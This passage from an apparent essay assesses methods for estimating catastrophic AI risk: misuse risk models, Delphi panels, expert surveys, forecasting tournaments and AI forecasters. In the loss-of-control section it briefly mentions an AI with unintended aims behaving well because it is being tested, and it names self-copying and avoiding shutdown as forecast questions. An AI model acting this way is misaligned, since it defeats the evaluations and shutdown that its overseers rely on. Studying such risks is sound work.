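6. Combine the estimates in a simulation that draws repeatedly from each expert's range of uncertainty.

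The expected damage per year is the product of the four factors. Suppose 100 groups each make ten attacks a year, 5% of the attacks succeed, and each success costs $1 million. The expected damage is $50 million. If AI raises every factor by half, the damage is multiplied by 1.5⁴, which brings it to about $253 million. A model like this can show how several modest increases combine into a large one, though errors in the estimates compound in the same way.

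*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) applied the method to nine kinds of cyberattack. In seven of them, the AI systems of the time increased the expected damage. All nine models started from threat intelligence and past cases, then used estimates of how AI would change each factor. For one scenario, nine cybersecurity experts supplied these estimates using the IDEA protocol, a structured way of questioning a panel. The team also had language models play the part of experts. Their estimates of probabilities were close to the human ones, but their estimates of quantities, such as the number of attackers, were often much lower. The human experts also disagreed more about quantities than about probabilities, and their disagreement grew as the benchmark tasks got harder. The estimates were therefore least certain for the most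 capable AI, which matters most for catastrophe risk. Murray and colleagues advise against using the exact numbers for decisions.

The fifth step is the weakest part of these models because nobody has measured how many more attackers appear, or how many more attacks succeed, when AI scores ten points higher on a benchmark. In *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management*, Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues (2025) stress that a capability score is an input to a risk estimate, not a measure of risk. They list validating the links between laboratory tests and real-world harm as future work. Active Site's trial shows how badly experts can misjudge such a link. However, the models record each guess separately, so evidence from a trial or an incident report can later replace it.

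Misuse is the most promising subject for this kind of model because some of its parts have precedents. Criminals already attack companies, and investigators can count the attacks and estimate the damage. Terrorists have tried to make biological weapons, mostly without success. GovAI's *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* combines case studies, reference classes, a forecasting survey and interviews in a model with six parameters. The absence of recent biological attacks also limits how high the baseline risk can plausibly be.

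Loss of control is much harder to model. It is possible to describe how it might happen, and *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) maps both a sudden and a gradual version step by step. Putting numbers on the steps is the difficulty:

- There is no baseline without AI to adjust, because the danger comes from the AI system itself.
- The number of attackers and attacks has no clear equivalent. A thousand copies of one model might all behave well or all fail together, so counting them as a thousand independent attempts could be badly wrong.
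- Good behaviour in a test may not carry over. Touzet and colleagues point out that developers lack a full account of how their systems work internally, and that laboratory results are unlikely to settle how the systems behave elsewhere. A system with unintended aims might also behave well because it is being tested.

Murray and colleagues intend their method to cover loss of control, but they have tested it extensively only on cyberattacks. They don't claim that it works for diffuse harms that build up over time through a series of effects, such as labour market disruption. A gradual loss of control might well be one of these harms.

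Even for misuse, the available models mostly cover events far smaller than a catastrophe. Killing a tenth of humanity would take about 8,000 times as many deaths as an epidemic that kills 100,000 people. To estimate the risk of the larger event from the risk of the smaller one, a forecaster also needs the probability that an epidemic that has already killed 100,000 people goes on to kill 800 million. Neither the virology test nor the laboratory trial provides much evidence about that probability.

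## The Delphi method

Risk models and conditional trees need people to supply the probabilities. Researchers usually ask several experts and must decide whether the experts should hear from each other before answering. The Delphi method is a compromise in which panelists answer the same questions several times, anonymously, and see a summary of the group's answers between rounds. The RAND Corporation, an American research organisation, designed the method in the 1950s to pool people's knowledge as a meeting does, without letting the most senior or dogmatic person dominate. Anonymity also lets panelists change their minds without losing face.

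Rowe and Wright (2001), in *Expert Opinions in Forecasting*, describe the classical procedure:

1. Panelists say which issues they think matter.
2. A facilitator turns these into a questionnaire, and the panelists answer with numbers.
3. The facilitator sends everyone the median answer and the quartiles, which mark off the lowest and highest quarters of the answers.
4. Panelists revise their answers if they wish. The facilitator may ask anyone outside the quartiles to explain why, again anonymously.
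5. The rounds continue until the answers are stable. The mean or median of the last round is the panel's forecast.

Most studies skip the open first round, and many circulate only the numbers.

### Delphi against averages and meetings

*The Delphi Technique as a Forecasting Tool* (Rowe and Wright, 1999) counted how often Delphi panels had beaten two simpler ways of getting judgments from a group.

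| Compared with | Delphi better | Delphi worse | No clear difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| The average of people who do not interact | 12 studies | 2 | 2 |
| An ordinary discussion group | 5 studies | 1 | 2 |

The first row is weaker evidence than it looks, because only five of the 12 studies found a clear improvement, and two of those five may have used the same data. In the other seven, the advantage was not statistically significant, appeared on only some of the questions or depended on the conditions. Rowe and Wright also found that Delphi had no consistent advantage over other structured group methods.

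Many of the panelists were students, and many of the questions had answers in an almanac, such as the diameter of Jupiter. Rowe and Wright think these simplified experiments may understate what a proper Delphi panel of experts can do. In one study, computing staff and naval personnel became more accurate over the rounds on questions about their own field and less accurate on others.

Two of the detailed results are discouraging for estimates of AI catastrophe. One study found that Delphi improved forecasts of when an event would happen but not of whether it would happen, and estimating the chance of a catastrophe is mainly about whether it will happen. Another study found that Delphi did better than discussion on almanac questions but worse on forecasting questions, though the forecasting questions may have been harder.

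The quality of Delphi research has been disputed since the 1970s. Sackman's *Delphi Critique* (1975) compared conventional Delphi studies with professional standards for experiments and questionnaires and concluded that they fell short. According to O'Brien, Twiss thought this conclusion lacked empirical support but deserved some weight because RAND had first published it. Olaf Helmer, who helped develop Delphi, rejected Sackman's critique completely but accepted that many other criticisms were justified. There were still few validation studies when *Introduction to Paper and Commentaries on the Delphi Technique* presented the 1999 review.

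### Holdouts and swingers

One explanation for Delphi's successes is that better-informed panelists ("holdouts") keep their answers, while those who are guessing ("swingers") move towards the group's average. The average then shifts towards the holdouts' answers.

Suppose the true answer to a question is 100. Two well-informed panelists say 100 and three others say 200, for an average of 160. If the three who said 200 move halfway to the average, they say 180, and the new average is 148. But if they hold firm and the two who were right move halfway, to 130, the average rises to 172. The method improves the average only if the accurate panelists hold more firmly to their answers than the others do.

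Rowe and Wright found some support for this explanation in a 1996 experiment, where the panelists who were most accurate in the first round changed their answers least. However, people may also keep their answers because they are confident, and confidence is an unreliable guide to knowledge. Several Delphi studies found no relationship between panelists' self-rated expertise and their actual expertise, though a few found that self-ratings had some value.

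In the same experiment, some panelists answered again without feedback, some saw statistics about the group's answers, and some saw the other panelists' reasons. Those who saw reasons were the least likely to change their forecasts, but the changes they made tended to improve accuracy. The other two groups made larger changes, which did not generally improve accuracy. Rowe and Wright therefore recommend that all panelists explain their answers, including those near the median, because people can reach the same number for different reasons.

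By sharing reasons, panelists can in principle also spot a badly framed question or a misleading analogy, which matters for rare events. Yet Goodwin and Wright observe that in most applications of Delphi, panelists have exchanged only numbers. They suggest adding a form of devil's advocacy, in which someone has to challenge the panel's shared assumptions.

### Agreement and accuracy

Delphi panelists' answers generally converge over the rounds, but this is weak evidence that they are approaching the truth. Panelists who see only a median learn what the others think but not why, so they may be yielding to the social pressure that Delphi was meant to remove. In one experiment, accuracy rose until the third round and then fell, and in another it stopped improving after the fourth. Rowe and Wright recommend stopping when the answers are stable, even if they still differ. If panelists have good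 reasons to disagree, further rounds can only produce a false consensus.

The IDEA protocol ("investigate, discuss, estimate, aggregate") is a variant of Delphi that does not seek consensus. Each expert researches the question and makes a private estimate. The experts then compare their anonymised estimates and discuss them, mainly to share evidence and check whether they understood the question the same way. Finally, each expert makes a second private estimate, and the researchers combine these mathematically.

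Murray and colleagues use IDEA in their risk models, where disagreement between experts makes the final result more uncertain instead of being averaged out. But discussion brings back the risk that the most eloquent people will have too much influence. Rowe and Wright found that an older method, which also places a discussion between two private estimates, did better than Delphi in some studies, worse in one and about the same in others.

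### The 272-expert study

*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026), the MIT study mentioned at the start, is the largest recent use of Delphi for AI risk, with 272 experts. The team emailed people from a database of authors and conference attendees, asked participants to nominate colleagues, opened a public sign-up form and approached professional networks. Of the 826 people invited from the database or through nominations, 163 took part. Experts needed at least two years in a relevant role or three substantial contributions to research on AI risk and governance.

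The survey covered 24 kinds of AI risk, from discrimination to AI pursuing its own goals. Experts rated only the risks on which they said they had expertise, so the number of raters per risk varied from 34 to 163. For each risk, they divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm over the next five years, from negligible to catastrophic. The three rounds took place in September, October and November 2025. Between rounds, the experts saw charts of the group's answers, one another's anonymous comments, and summaries of those comments. In the later rounds, their earlier answers were already filled in, which saved time but made it easy to leave them unchanged. All three rounds were finished by 214 experts (79%).

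The top level of harm included more than a million deaths, at least $100 billion in losses, and intangible outcomes such as global democratic collapse or a worldwide loss of privacy. The experts gave 18 of the 24 risks an average chance of at least 10% of reaching this level by late 2030 if governments and companies took no additional measures. The table shows the five risks with the highest expected severity, and how the averages changed if governments and companies made "pragmatic and cost-effective efforts" to reduce the risks.

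| Risk | Chance of catastrophic harm | 95% confidence interval | With pragmatic efforts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous AI capabilities | 21.5% | 16.9–26.4% | 12% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 21.0% | 15.1–27.5% | 12% |
| Concentration of power | 18.0% | 12.1–24.8% | 11% |
| Competition between developers or states | 16.6% | 12.0–21.6% | 7% |
| False or misleading information | 12.8% | 8.9–18.1% | 5–10% |

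If 18 independent risks each had a 10% chance, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be

1 − 0.9¹⁸ ≈ 85%

Saeri and colleagues warn against this calculation because they did not ask for the chance of at least one catastrophe and the outcomes are probably correlated. They are right that 85% doesn't follow from the answers, because if every catastrophe involved dangerous capabilities, the chance of at least one would be only 21.5%.

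Correlation can't remove the problem entirely, though. If each of the 18 categories has at least a 10% chance of reaching the catastrophic level, then on average at least 1.8 of them will reach it, however strongly they are correlated. For the chance of any catastrophe to be as low as 21.5%, each catastrophe would have to fall under at least eight categories on average (1.8 / 0.215 ≈ 8.4).

The categories certainly overlap to some extent. Saeri and colleagues note that an AI system used to help make a bioweapon could belong under both weapons and dangerous capabilities. An expert on competition or governance failures might count the same attack again, as the result of a race between companies or weak regulation. Even if the typical catastrophe were counted under four or five categories, the chance of at least one catastrophe by 2030 would still be about 40% or more. A panelist who gave all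 these answers should be willing to defend that number.

Different people rated different risks, so the sum of the averages may not match any panelist's view. Rowe and Wright cite evidence that the more mutually exclusive events people assign probabilities to, the further the total exceeds 100%. They recommend showing forecasters such inconsistencies and letting them revise their answers. Also asking the panel for the chance of a catastrophe from at least one of the 24 risks would have made this possible.

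### How broad is "catastrophic"?

The Delphi study's estimates look much less alarming given that its threshold for a catastrophe was a million deaths. The median LEAP expert's 0.3% chance by 2030 was for a catastrophe with about 800 times as many deaths. Saeri and colleagues similarly cite stricter definitions to explain the gap between their results and those of forecasting tournaments, which found a 0.01% to 0.35% chance by 2030.

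The financial threshold for a catastrophe is even lower. The team raised it from $10 billion to $100 billion after a pilot test, because some of the risks already cause more than $10 billion of damage a year. This left a $50 billion loss in a gap between "severe" and "catastrophic". But if experts added up the losses over five years, $20 billion a year would be enough. One panelist wrote that pragmatic measures would struggle to keep the cost of discriminatory AI below that level. Losses from bad hiring and lending decisions could then add up slowly and count as a catastrophe, as a pandemic would.

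LEAP's smaller harm event (50 deaths or $100 billion of damage) is a better comparison, and its implied chance is about 31% by 2035. The Delphi panel's estimate of 40% or more by 2030 is hard to reconcile with this unless the panel put a lot of weight on accumulated losses or intangible harms, or was more pessimistic.

Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that people who volunteer for such surveys may be unusually worried, and that specialists may be especially worried about their own subject. They also report means, while LEAP reports medians. If nine experts say 2% and a tenth says 92%, the median is 2% and the mean is 11%. The difference matters here because the experts disagreed most about how likely catastrophic outcomes are.

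Vasco Grilo, commenting on *[New Paper] Prioritizing Risks from AI* (Slattery 2026), asked how much the probabilities would change if the questions covered all causes instead of only AI. If they would change little, he suggested, AI may not have increased these risks and may only have become associated with them as it became widespread. During the study, a panelist similarly asked whether harm meant total harm or the difference from a world without AI. Both objections apply strongly to inequality and misinformation, which existed long before AI, but less to AI systems that pursue their own goals.

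Saeri and colleagues describe their figures as summaries of expert belief, not calibrated frequencies. They call 10% a reference level and say that small changes to the definitions could move some risks across it. MIT's less careful public summary states that 18 risks "carry" at least a 10% probability of catastrophe and that this would be intolerable under most risk-governance frameworks. The paper's examples of such frameworks are American dam-safety guidelines. Engineers can study past dam failures, so a limit designed for their estimates doesn't transfer easily to this panel's beliefs. The study is more useful for its original purpose of ranking risks, although the top three all have an average severity of 3.49 out of 5.

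### Language models as panelists

A Delphi study takes months and needs specialists who may charge hundreds of dollars an hour. In *Scalable Delphi*, Lorenz and Fritz (2026) replaced the specialists with language models. Five copies of a model play different experts, such as a malware analyst and a former intelligence officer. Each gives an estimate with reasons, another copy summarises the arguments without saying who made them, and the panelists revise their answers.

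To test the panel's accuracy, Lorenz and Fritz used three cybersecurity benchmarks with published results for many AI agents. They hid one result at a time and asked the panel to estimate it from the rest. The table shows the average error in percentage points for two models from 2025, and for simply guessing the average of the other agents' results.

| Benchmark | GPT-5.1 | Claude Opus 4.1 | Simple rule |
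|---|---|---|---|
| BountyBench (finding, exploiting and fixing flaws) | 5.7 | 6.1 | 12.3 |
| Cybench (hacking puzzles) | 4.5 | 4.9 | 20.0 |
| CyberGym (producing exploits for known flaws) | 5.6 | 4.9 | 16.7 |

The correlation between estimates and true results ranged from 0.91 to 0.98. These high correlations are weak evidence about Delphi, because the tests used a single round and averaged the five answers. The models also relied heavily on knowing which agent they were judging. When Lorenz and Fritz hid the names of the agents and benchmarks, the correlation within each type of task fell to between −0.40 and 0.30. Nobody has comparable knowledge of the AI systems that might cause a catastrophe decades from now.

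Lorenz and Fritz used two rounds when they repeated three studies of human experts. In the first study, two human panels had estimated the chance that attackers would succeed in developing malware with help from AI systems at five levels of ability. GPT-5.1's estimates differed from the first panel's by an average of 5.0 percentage points, and Opus 4.1's by 12.8. The two human panels differed from each other by 16.6, so matching one of them is not a demanding test. The choice of panel can also matter more than the choice between people and a language model.

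The second study concerned ransomware. The models came close to the human medians for probabilities but diverged on numbers of attackers and attacks. They also gave much lower figures for ransom payments because most had included victims who don't pay in the average, as their written reasoning showed. Once the question specified only victims who pay, GPT-5.1's estimates came within 6% of the human median. Researchers could use panels of models to find ambiguous questions before spending experts' time on them.

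The third study asked how much melting ice sheets would raise sea levels. For 2050 with high warming, both models gave about 65 mm, roughly half the human median of 120 mm. For 2300, the two models' medians differed by a factor of 2.6. The models agreed with people most on questions near known baselines and least on distant extrapolations. An estimate of AI catastrophe by 2100 is also a distant extrapolation.

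The ransomware study also gives an example of agreement without new information. In the first round, different personas running on the same model differed by 2.4 percentage points, and the same persona running on different models differed by 4.8. After the feedback, the gap between personas shrank to 0.5 points, while the gap between models barely changed, falling to 4.4. Lorenz and Fritz therefore recommend judging uncertainty by the first-round spread and by disagreement between models, not by the final spread within a panel.

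### Do AI risk panels know different things?

Delphi needs panelists who know different things relevant to the answer. When one researcher gave every panelist the same information, Delphi did no better than a simple average, and Rowe and Wright comment that it had no basis for doing better. Five copies of one language model are close to this situation, even if they are given different job titles.

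Members of human panels on AI risk know different things. A cybersecurity specialist knows how attacks fail, a virologist knows which laboratory steps are difficult, and staff at leading AI companies know about systems that the public hasn't seen. Exchanging reasons could help with questions that draw on all three kinds of knowledge. But the panel has to include these people, and in the 272-expert study only nine participants said they worked at a frontier AI company, compared with 102 at universities.

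It is much less clear that anyone knows more than others about whether a very capable AI system would take control from humanity. Goodwin and Wright point out that experts on rare events can't learn from feedback because there are hardly any outcomes. Some panelists will know more about how current systems behave, but their confidence about future ones has never been tested. The panelists who hold firm may then be the most committed, not the best informed, and those who change their estimates will have no good way to tell which. Long exchanges of arguments between experts and superforecasters have also failed to produce agreement.

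Delphi is therefore better for estimating the parts of a risk model, such as how many groups could use a given capability, than for estimating the probability of the catastrophe itself. Even for those parts, most of a panel can share the same error, as the virologists did about the laboratory trial, and another round of Delphi would not have corrected theirs.

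## Debate, track records and whom to trust

Delphi panelists gain little by changing anyone's mind, but in 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute paid participants in its Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament to persuade each other. Astral Codex Ten's *The Extinction Tournament* describes the plan, which was for domain experts and superforecasters to reach shared estimates through debate. The two groups didn't reach agreement, so anyone using the results has to decide which group to trust.

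### The 2022 tournament

The tournament had 169 participants and ran from June to October in four stages. Participants first made forecasts alone. They then worked in teams made up only of experts or only of superforecasters. In the third stage the organisers mixed the two groups, and in the fourth each team read the forecasts and arguments of another team. According to *Results from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*, the organisers rewarded accurate predictions and written arguments that made other people's forecasts more accurate.

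The table gives the median forecasts for 2100. A catastrophe here is an event that kills more than 10% of people within five years.

| Event by 2100 | Experts | Superforecasters | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe from any cause | 20% | 9% | 2.2 |
| Extinction from any cause | 6% | 1% | 6 |
| Catastrophe caused by AI | 12% | 2.1% | 5.6 |
| Extinction caused by AI | 3% | 0.38% | 7.9 |
| Extinction caused by nuclear war | 0.55% | 0.074% | 7.4 |

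The Forecasting Research Institute reports that the groups were furthest apart on AI and closest on nuclear war, measured in percentage points. As a ratio, though, their gap on extinction from nuclear war is almost as wide as their gap on extinction from AI. Participants who gave high estimates for AI also tended to give high estimates for biological risks and nuclear weapons, so part of the disagreement seems to be about how fragile the world is in general rather than about AI.

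Few people changed their minds, even among the most active participants. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) point out in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* that this would be puzzling if everyone were weighing the evidence impartially. A superforecaster whose estimate was 0.38%, and who saw even a one-in-ten chance that the experts' 3% was right, should have moved to 0.64%. They suggest that participants instead looked for evidence that confirmed their views, which is easier to do when outcomes won't test the forecasts for decades. In support, they note that the strongest believers in AI risk made extreme forecasts about the long run but not about the short run. That pattern could also arise without bias, since someone who expects AI to become dangerous only once it is far more capable would make the same forecasts.

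Some participants blamed the format. In comments on the institute's announcement, one said they spent about 90 minutes on an initial forecast about pandemics, then waited more than a week for feedback, by which time they no longer remembered their reasoning well. Most of the dozen or so people on that participant's team used anonymous usernames. Another participant said they had never changed their mind in a slow comment thread and wished the teams had held calls. A third suspected that strong team identities had made both sides stubborn.

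The tournament's sample was also a problem. 51% of the experts dropped out, compared with 19% of the superforecasters, which left many superforecasters without the experts who were meant to persuade them. About 42% of the experts had attended a meetup of effective altruists, a movement that has long treated AI as one of the greatest dangers to humanity, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. The experts' median is therefore a poor guide to what AI specialists in general believe. One reader proposed a control group of academics in unrelated fields who were willing to give up as many hours. If these academics also gave high estimates, the explanation might be the kind of person who volunteers for such a tournament.

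### The adversarial collaboration

The Forecasting Research Institute then tried a smaller, more intensive version that avoided several of these problems. In April and May 2023 it brought together 11 people who were very worried about AI and 11 who were not. The concerned group were domain experts recommended by staff at Open Philanthropy, which funded the project, and by other effective altruists. Nine of the 11 sceptics were superforecasters. For eight weeks the participants read background material, wrote to each other, held video calls and looked for cruxes, meaning questions whose answers would change their minds. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median concerned participant spent 31. The institute published the results in 2024 as *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*. In the table, an existential catastrophe means extinction or the collapse of civilisation.

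| Median forecast | Sceptics | Concerned |
|---|---|---|
| AI causes an existential catastrophe by 2100, at the start | 0.10% | 25% |
| The same, at the end | 0.12% | 20% |
| By 2100, AI exceeds human cognitive performance in over 95% of economically relevant domains | 90% | 88% |
| AI does severe harm to humanity within 1,000 years | 30% | 40% |
| Year when AI replaces humans as the main force shaping the future | 2450 | 2045 |

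The odds implied by the two medians differed by a factor of 333 at the start and 208 at the end. Many participants said their views had changed for reasons other than the arguments they heard during the project.

Each group could summarise the other's arguments well, so ignorance of the other side doesn't seem to explain the gap. But a reader noticed that the sceptics' summary of the concerned group's position left out an important point, that avoiding extinction requires many things to go right. The concerned group had put this first in its own summary. Nate Soares makes the same point against multi-step arguments like Carlsmith's.

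Different expectations about the next few years don't explain much of the disagreement either. One of the best cruxes was whether METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, or a similar group would find by 2030 that an AI had dangerous abilities such as copying itself and avoiding shutdown. The participants' own forecasts implied that learning the answer would, on average, close about 1.2 points of a 22.7-point gap, or 5%. People discuss the economic effects of AI far more, but these were weak cruxes. For the sceptics, the most informative questions concerned lethal technologies and demonstrations of AI seeking power, while for the concerned group they were mostly about research on making AI safe. Both groups would learn a lot from whether their peers changed their minds, which suggests that people take some of their beliefs about AI risk from those around them.

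The sceptics' low starting forecasts limit how far any question could be expected to move them. By the law of total probability, a result can raise someone's forecast from 0.12% to 20% only if they gave that result a chance of 0.6% or less (0.12 / 20). Because such a result is so unlikely in the sceptics' own view, it adds little to a question's average effect on their forecasts. Someone at 20%, by contrast, could coherently see up to an 80% chance of finding evidence that would lower their forecast to 0.12%. The concerned group did not think anything they would learn by 2030 could reassure them that much.

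The groups agreed more over longer time horizons. Both gave about a 90% chance that AI would surpass people at nearly all economically relevant cognitive work by 2100. The sceptics gave a 30% chance that AI would cause extinction, a major fall in population or very low well-being within the next thousand years, and the concerned group gave 40%. If the yearly risk were constant, 30% over a thousand years would mean about 2.7% by 2100, more than 20 times the sceptics' figure for an existential catastrophe by then. The sceptics must therefore expect most of this harm to come later or to stop short of extinction and collapse. Many of them considered their own estimates worryingly high.

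Four beliefs separated the groups:

- how long AI will take to become far more capable than people in every relevant domain;
- how often AI systems will develop goals that could lead to extinction;
- whether killing every human will remain difficult even for a very advanced AI;
- how well society will respond to the danger.

These disagreements reflected different starting points. The sceptics began with the observation that the world usually changes slowly, and the concerned group with the fact that many large mammals died out after humans arrived. The concerned group also put more trust in theoretical arguments with several steps. Readers disagreed about what this difference means. One thought it was inevitable, because anyone who predicts a break with the past has to explain why it will happen, while a sceptic can point to the record. Another replied that long arguments about the future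 are usually wrong, and that an argument that fails to persuade people with excellent forecasting records is probably not good enough to be an exception.

The weight that reply deserves depends on how well forecasting records predict accuracy on this subject. Superforecasters earn the title on questions about elections and border incidents, where predictions based on theory are rarely more accurate than those based on the historical record. The tournament's short-range questions are a closer test because some of them were about AI.

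### What the first results showed

By mid-2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had resolved. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* reports that superforecasters and experts answering questions in their own field were about equally accurate. The best and worst groups of participants differed by only 0.18 standard deviations, which could easily be due to chance. The median participant outperformed educated members of the public by 1.82 standard deviations, about ten times that difference.

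Neither group's members beat either of two simple rules, one that assumed nothing would change and one that extended the current trend. The participants' median forecast was about one standard deviation more accurate than a typical individual's. There is weak evidence that this median beat the no-change rule, but it did not beat the trend rule.

The rules did well partly because many questions concerned rare events that didn't happen or quantities that move slowly. Anyone who expects little to happen will score well on such questions, whether or not they understand the subject. The questions are therefore a poor test of people who predict something unprecedented.

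The AI questions were different, because a great deal happened. The table shows the probabilities that each group gave to the results AI achieved.

| Result | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH (competition mathematics) | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Score on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 25% | 7.2% |
| Score on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |
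| Average | 24.6% | 9.7% |

Both groups underestimated AI progress, the superforecasters by more. The four results are far from independent, since all of them depended on how quickly language models improved. Multiplying the ratios between the columns would favour the experts by about 65 to 1, but that would require independent results. Treating the four as one surprise gives a ratio between 2 and 4 to 1, which is a modest reason to prefer the experts on AI progress.

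The climate questions are a reason not to conclude more than that. The median superforecaster expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $4.50 a kilogram in 2024 and the median expert expected $3.50, but it cost $7.50. Machines captured 10,000 tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air that year, while the superforecasters had expected 32 times as much and the experts 60 times as much. In both fields the experts predicted faster technological change than the superforecasters did, which was more accurate for AI but less accurate for climate. The AI experts may have understood their subject better, or experts in both fields may just have been more optimistic about technology and the AI experts got lucky.

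Newer evidence on AI is consistent with the benchmarks. In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) compared forecasts with 18 months of progress. Superforecasters and the public underestimated progress the most, AI experts underestimated it less, and the heads of AI companies slightly overestimated it. It therefore makes sense to give specialists more weight than generalists on AI capabilities over the next few years.

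That advice has limited bearing on catastrophe risk. In the adversarial collaboration, both sides already expected AI to surpass people at nearly all economically relevant cognitive work by 2100. A sceptic should worry somewhat more if such systems arrive earlier. But the sceptic can still believe that they will rarely pursue dangerous goals, and the benchmark results provide no evidence about that.

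### What a missing correlation can show

The correlations between tournament participants' short-range accuracy and their estimates of the various long-term risks were all close to zero, and none was statistically significant. Short-range accuracy therefore gives little reason to trust the low estimates over the high ones, or vice versa.

In this tournament, the better forecasters were neither more nor less worried about AI than the others, which bears on the claim that good forecasters aren't worried. A reader of the original announcement had already noticed that several forecasters with outstanding recent records, including a group called Samotsvety, gave higher estimates of AI risk than the average superforecaster, but admitted that the sample was tiny and possibly biased.

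But the result is compatible with a real link between forecasting skill and risk estimates. Even with all 169 participants, the margin of error around a correlation of zero is about ±0.15, and it widens as people drop out. The scores also measure skill imprecisely, because they are based on only 38 questions, some of them closely related. If the correlation between scores and true skill were 0.5, a correlation of 0.3 between true skill and risk estimates would show up as only 0.15 (0.5 × 0.3), which this test could easily miss.

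The analysis also compared people's accuracy with how high their risk estimates were, which can miss skill that carries over perfectly. Suppose the true risk is 2%, the good forecasters all say between 1% and 3%, and the poor ones are split evenly between 0.1% and 30%. The good forecasters estimate the risk much better, but they are no more likely than the others to give a high or low estimate. Their skill shows in how closely they agree with each other. Comparing the spread of estimates within each level of accuracy would also help, though forecasters can also agree because they share a mistake.

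More questions will resolve in 2030, including some on which the groups differ sharply. One is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will affirm by then that artificial general intelligence exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and experts 9%. If he does, the result will favour the experts by 9 to 1, and if he doesn't, it will favour the superforecasters by only 1.09 to 1 (0.99 / 0.91).

### Scoring forecasts without outcomes

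Since nobody can wait until 2100, researchers have looked for something else to score. Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022), in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, set out a method called reciprocal scoring, which replaces the missing outcome with the opinion of other forecasters. If *f* is a person's forecast and *m* is the median forecast of a separate group of skilled forecasters, the penalty is

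(*f* − *m*)²

This is the Brier score for a single question, with *m* in place of the outcome. It is meant to reward honest effort. If you believe that the other group is skilled, has the same evidence and is trying to find the right answer, the best way to predict its median is to work out the right answer yourself. The other group faces the same incentive, so both groups should try to find the right answer.

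The tournament asked participants to predict one another's forecasts and paid bonuses to those who both did this well and wrote persuasive arguments. The institute calls skill at predicting others' forecasts intersubjective accuracy. Participants who were better at it gave lower estimates of the risk of catastrophe and extinction from every source. Karger and colleagues found that strong believers in AI risk overestimated other people's long-range forecasts of AI risk.

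This result doesn't show that the lower estimates are more reliable, because it could appear even if intersubjective accuracy had nothing to do with the truth. People tend to assume that others think as they do. Suppose the group's median is 1%, and two people trying to predict it each guess a figure halfway between it and their own belief on a logarithmic scale. Someone who believes 20% will guess about 4.5%, and someone who believes 0.01% will guess 0.1%. If the penalty is the squared error in percentage points, the first person's is about 12 and the second's is about 0.8. The second person's belief is further from the median in relative terms (a factor of 100 against a factor of 20), but their penalty is about 15 times smaller because a guess below 1% can miss the median by at most one percentage point.

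Reciprocal scoring also depends on the other group being right on average. On the olympiad question, superforecasters gave a 2.3% chance to the outcome that occurred. A forecaster who had said 60% would have had a good Brier score of 0.16, but a reciprocal penalty of 0.33 against the superforecasters. Someone who copied their 2.3% would have had a reciprocal penalty of zero and a Brier score of 0.95, close to the worst possible. Reciprocal scoring works best when errors are individual and cancel out in the median, but forecasters have made the same error on AI progress.

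Predicting other people's opinions is a fair test of whether someone understands the debate. Someone who expects most informed people to share their alarm, and finds that they don't, learns that their own circle may be unrepresentative. They may also want to ask what the others know. But understanding what everyone else believes may not give them a better idea of how dangerous AI is.

### AI models as forecasters

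The newest forecasters to consider trusting are AI systems. AIRO, which the Forecasting Research Institute launched in September 2026, began with four models: GPT-6 Astra, GPT-5.5 Pro, Fable 5.1 and Opus 5. The institute chose the highest scorers on an index of general AI ability, with no more than one from each model family. Each model searches the web, reads what it finds and submits its probabilities with a short explanation and its main sources. These were the median forecasts on 10 September for a catastrophe that kills at least 10% of the world's population.

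| Deadline | Caused by AI | From any cause |
|---|---|---|
| Within 12 months | 0.01% | 0.04% |
| By 2030 | 0.47% | 1.1% |
| By 2050 | 6% | 8.5% |
| By 2100 | 12.3% | 19% |

The individual models differed considerably. For an AI catastrophe by 2050, Opus 5 gave 1.5% and GPT-6 Astra 7.5%.

An automated panel can answer hundreds of questions every week and show how its estimates respond to news. But the institute's main reason for trusting the estimates is that AI has reached the level of superforecasters on ForecastBench, a benchmark that the institute also runs. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *How well can large language models predict the future?*, the best language model in October 2025 had a difficulty-adjusted Brier score of 0.101, behind the superforecasters' 0.081. Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* describes a LEAP survey, published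 in February 2026, in which the median superforecaster expected AI to beat the human score by 2028, the median expert by 2030 and the public by 2033. AI had matched the superforecasters' score by July 2026.

Half of the questions on ForecastBench come from standard data series, such as stock prices and temperatures, and half come from prediction markets and similar platforms. The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reports that the top system, built by Cassi AI, was statistically indistinguishable from the superforecasters overall and ranked above their median on market questions. Systems from xAI and Google DeepMind were also statistically indistinguishable from the superforecasters. The institute acknowledges that the human forecasts date from 2024 and that it has to adjust statistically for people and machines having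 answered different questions.

Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects that those superforecasters worked largely alone and hardly updated their answers, whereas superforecasters normally discuss questions in teams. Good Judgment has a financial interest because it sells superforecasts, but its research tradition supports the point about teams.

A more recent comparison suggests that the claim of near-parity is right anyway. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson 2026) describes a contest between ten professional forecasters at the platform Metaculus and a team of the ten best AI forecasters. The humans won by 0.26 points per question, a difference that could easily be due to chance (p = 0.935). In the second quarter of 2025, they had won by 20 points per question. The best individual humans still have an edge, since four of the ten professionals beat every AI.

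AI forecasters are now about as accurate as excellent human forecasters on questions that resolve soon. It is harder to say where that accuracy comes from and whether AIRO can draw on the same source.

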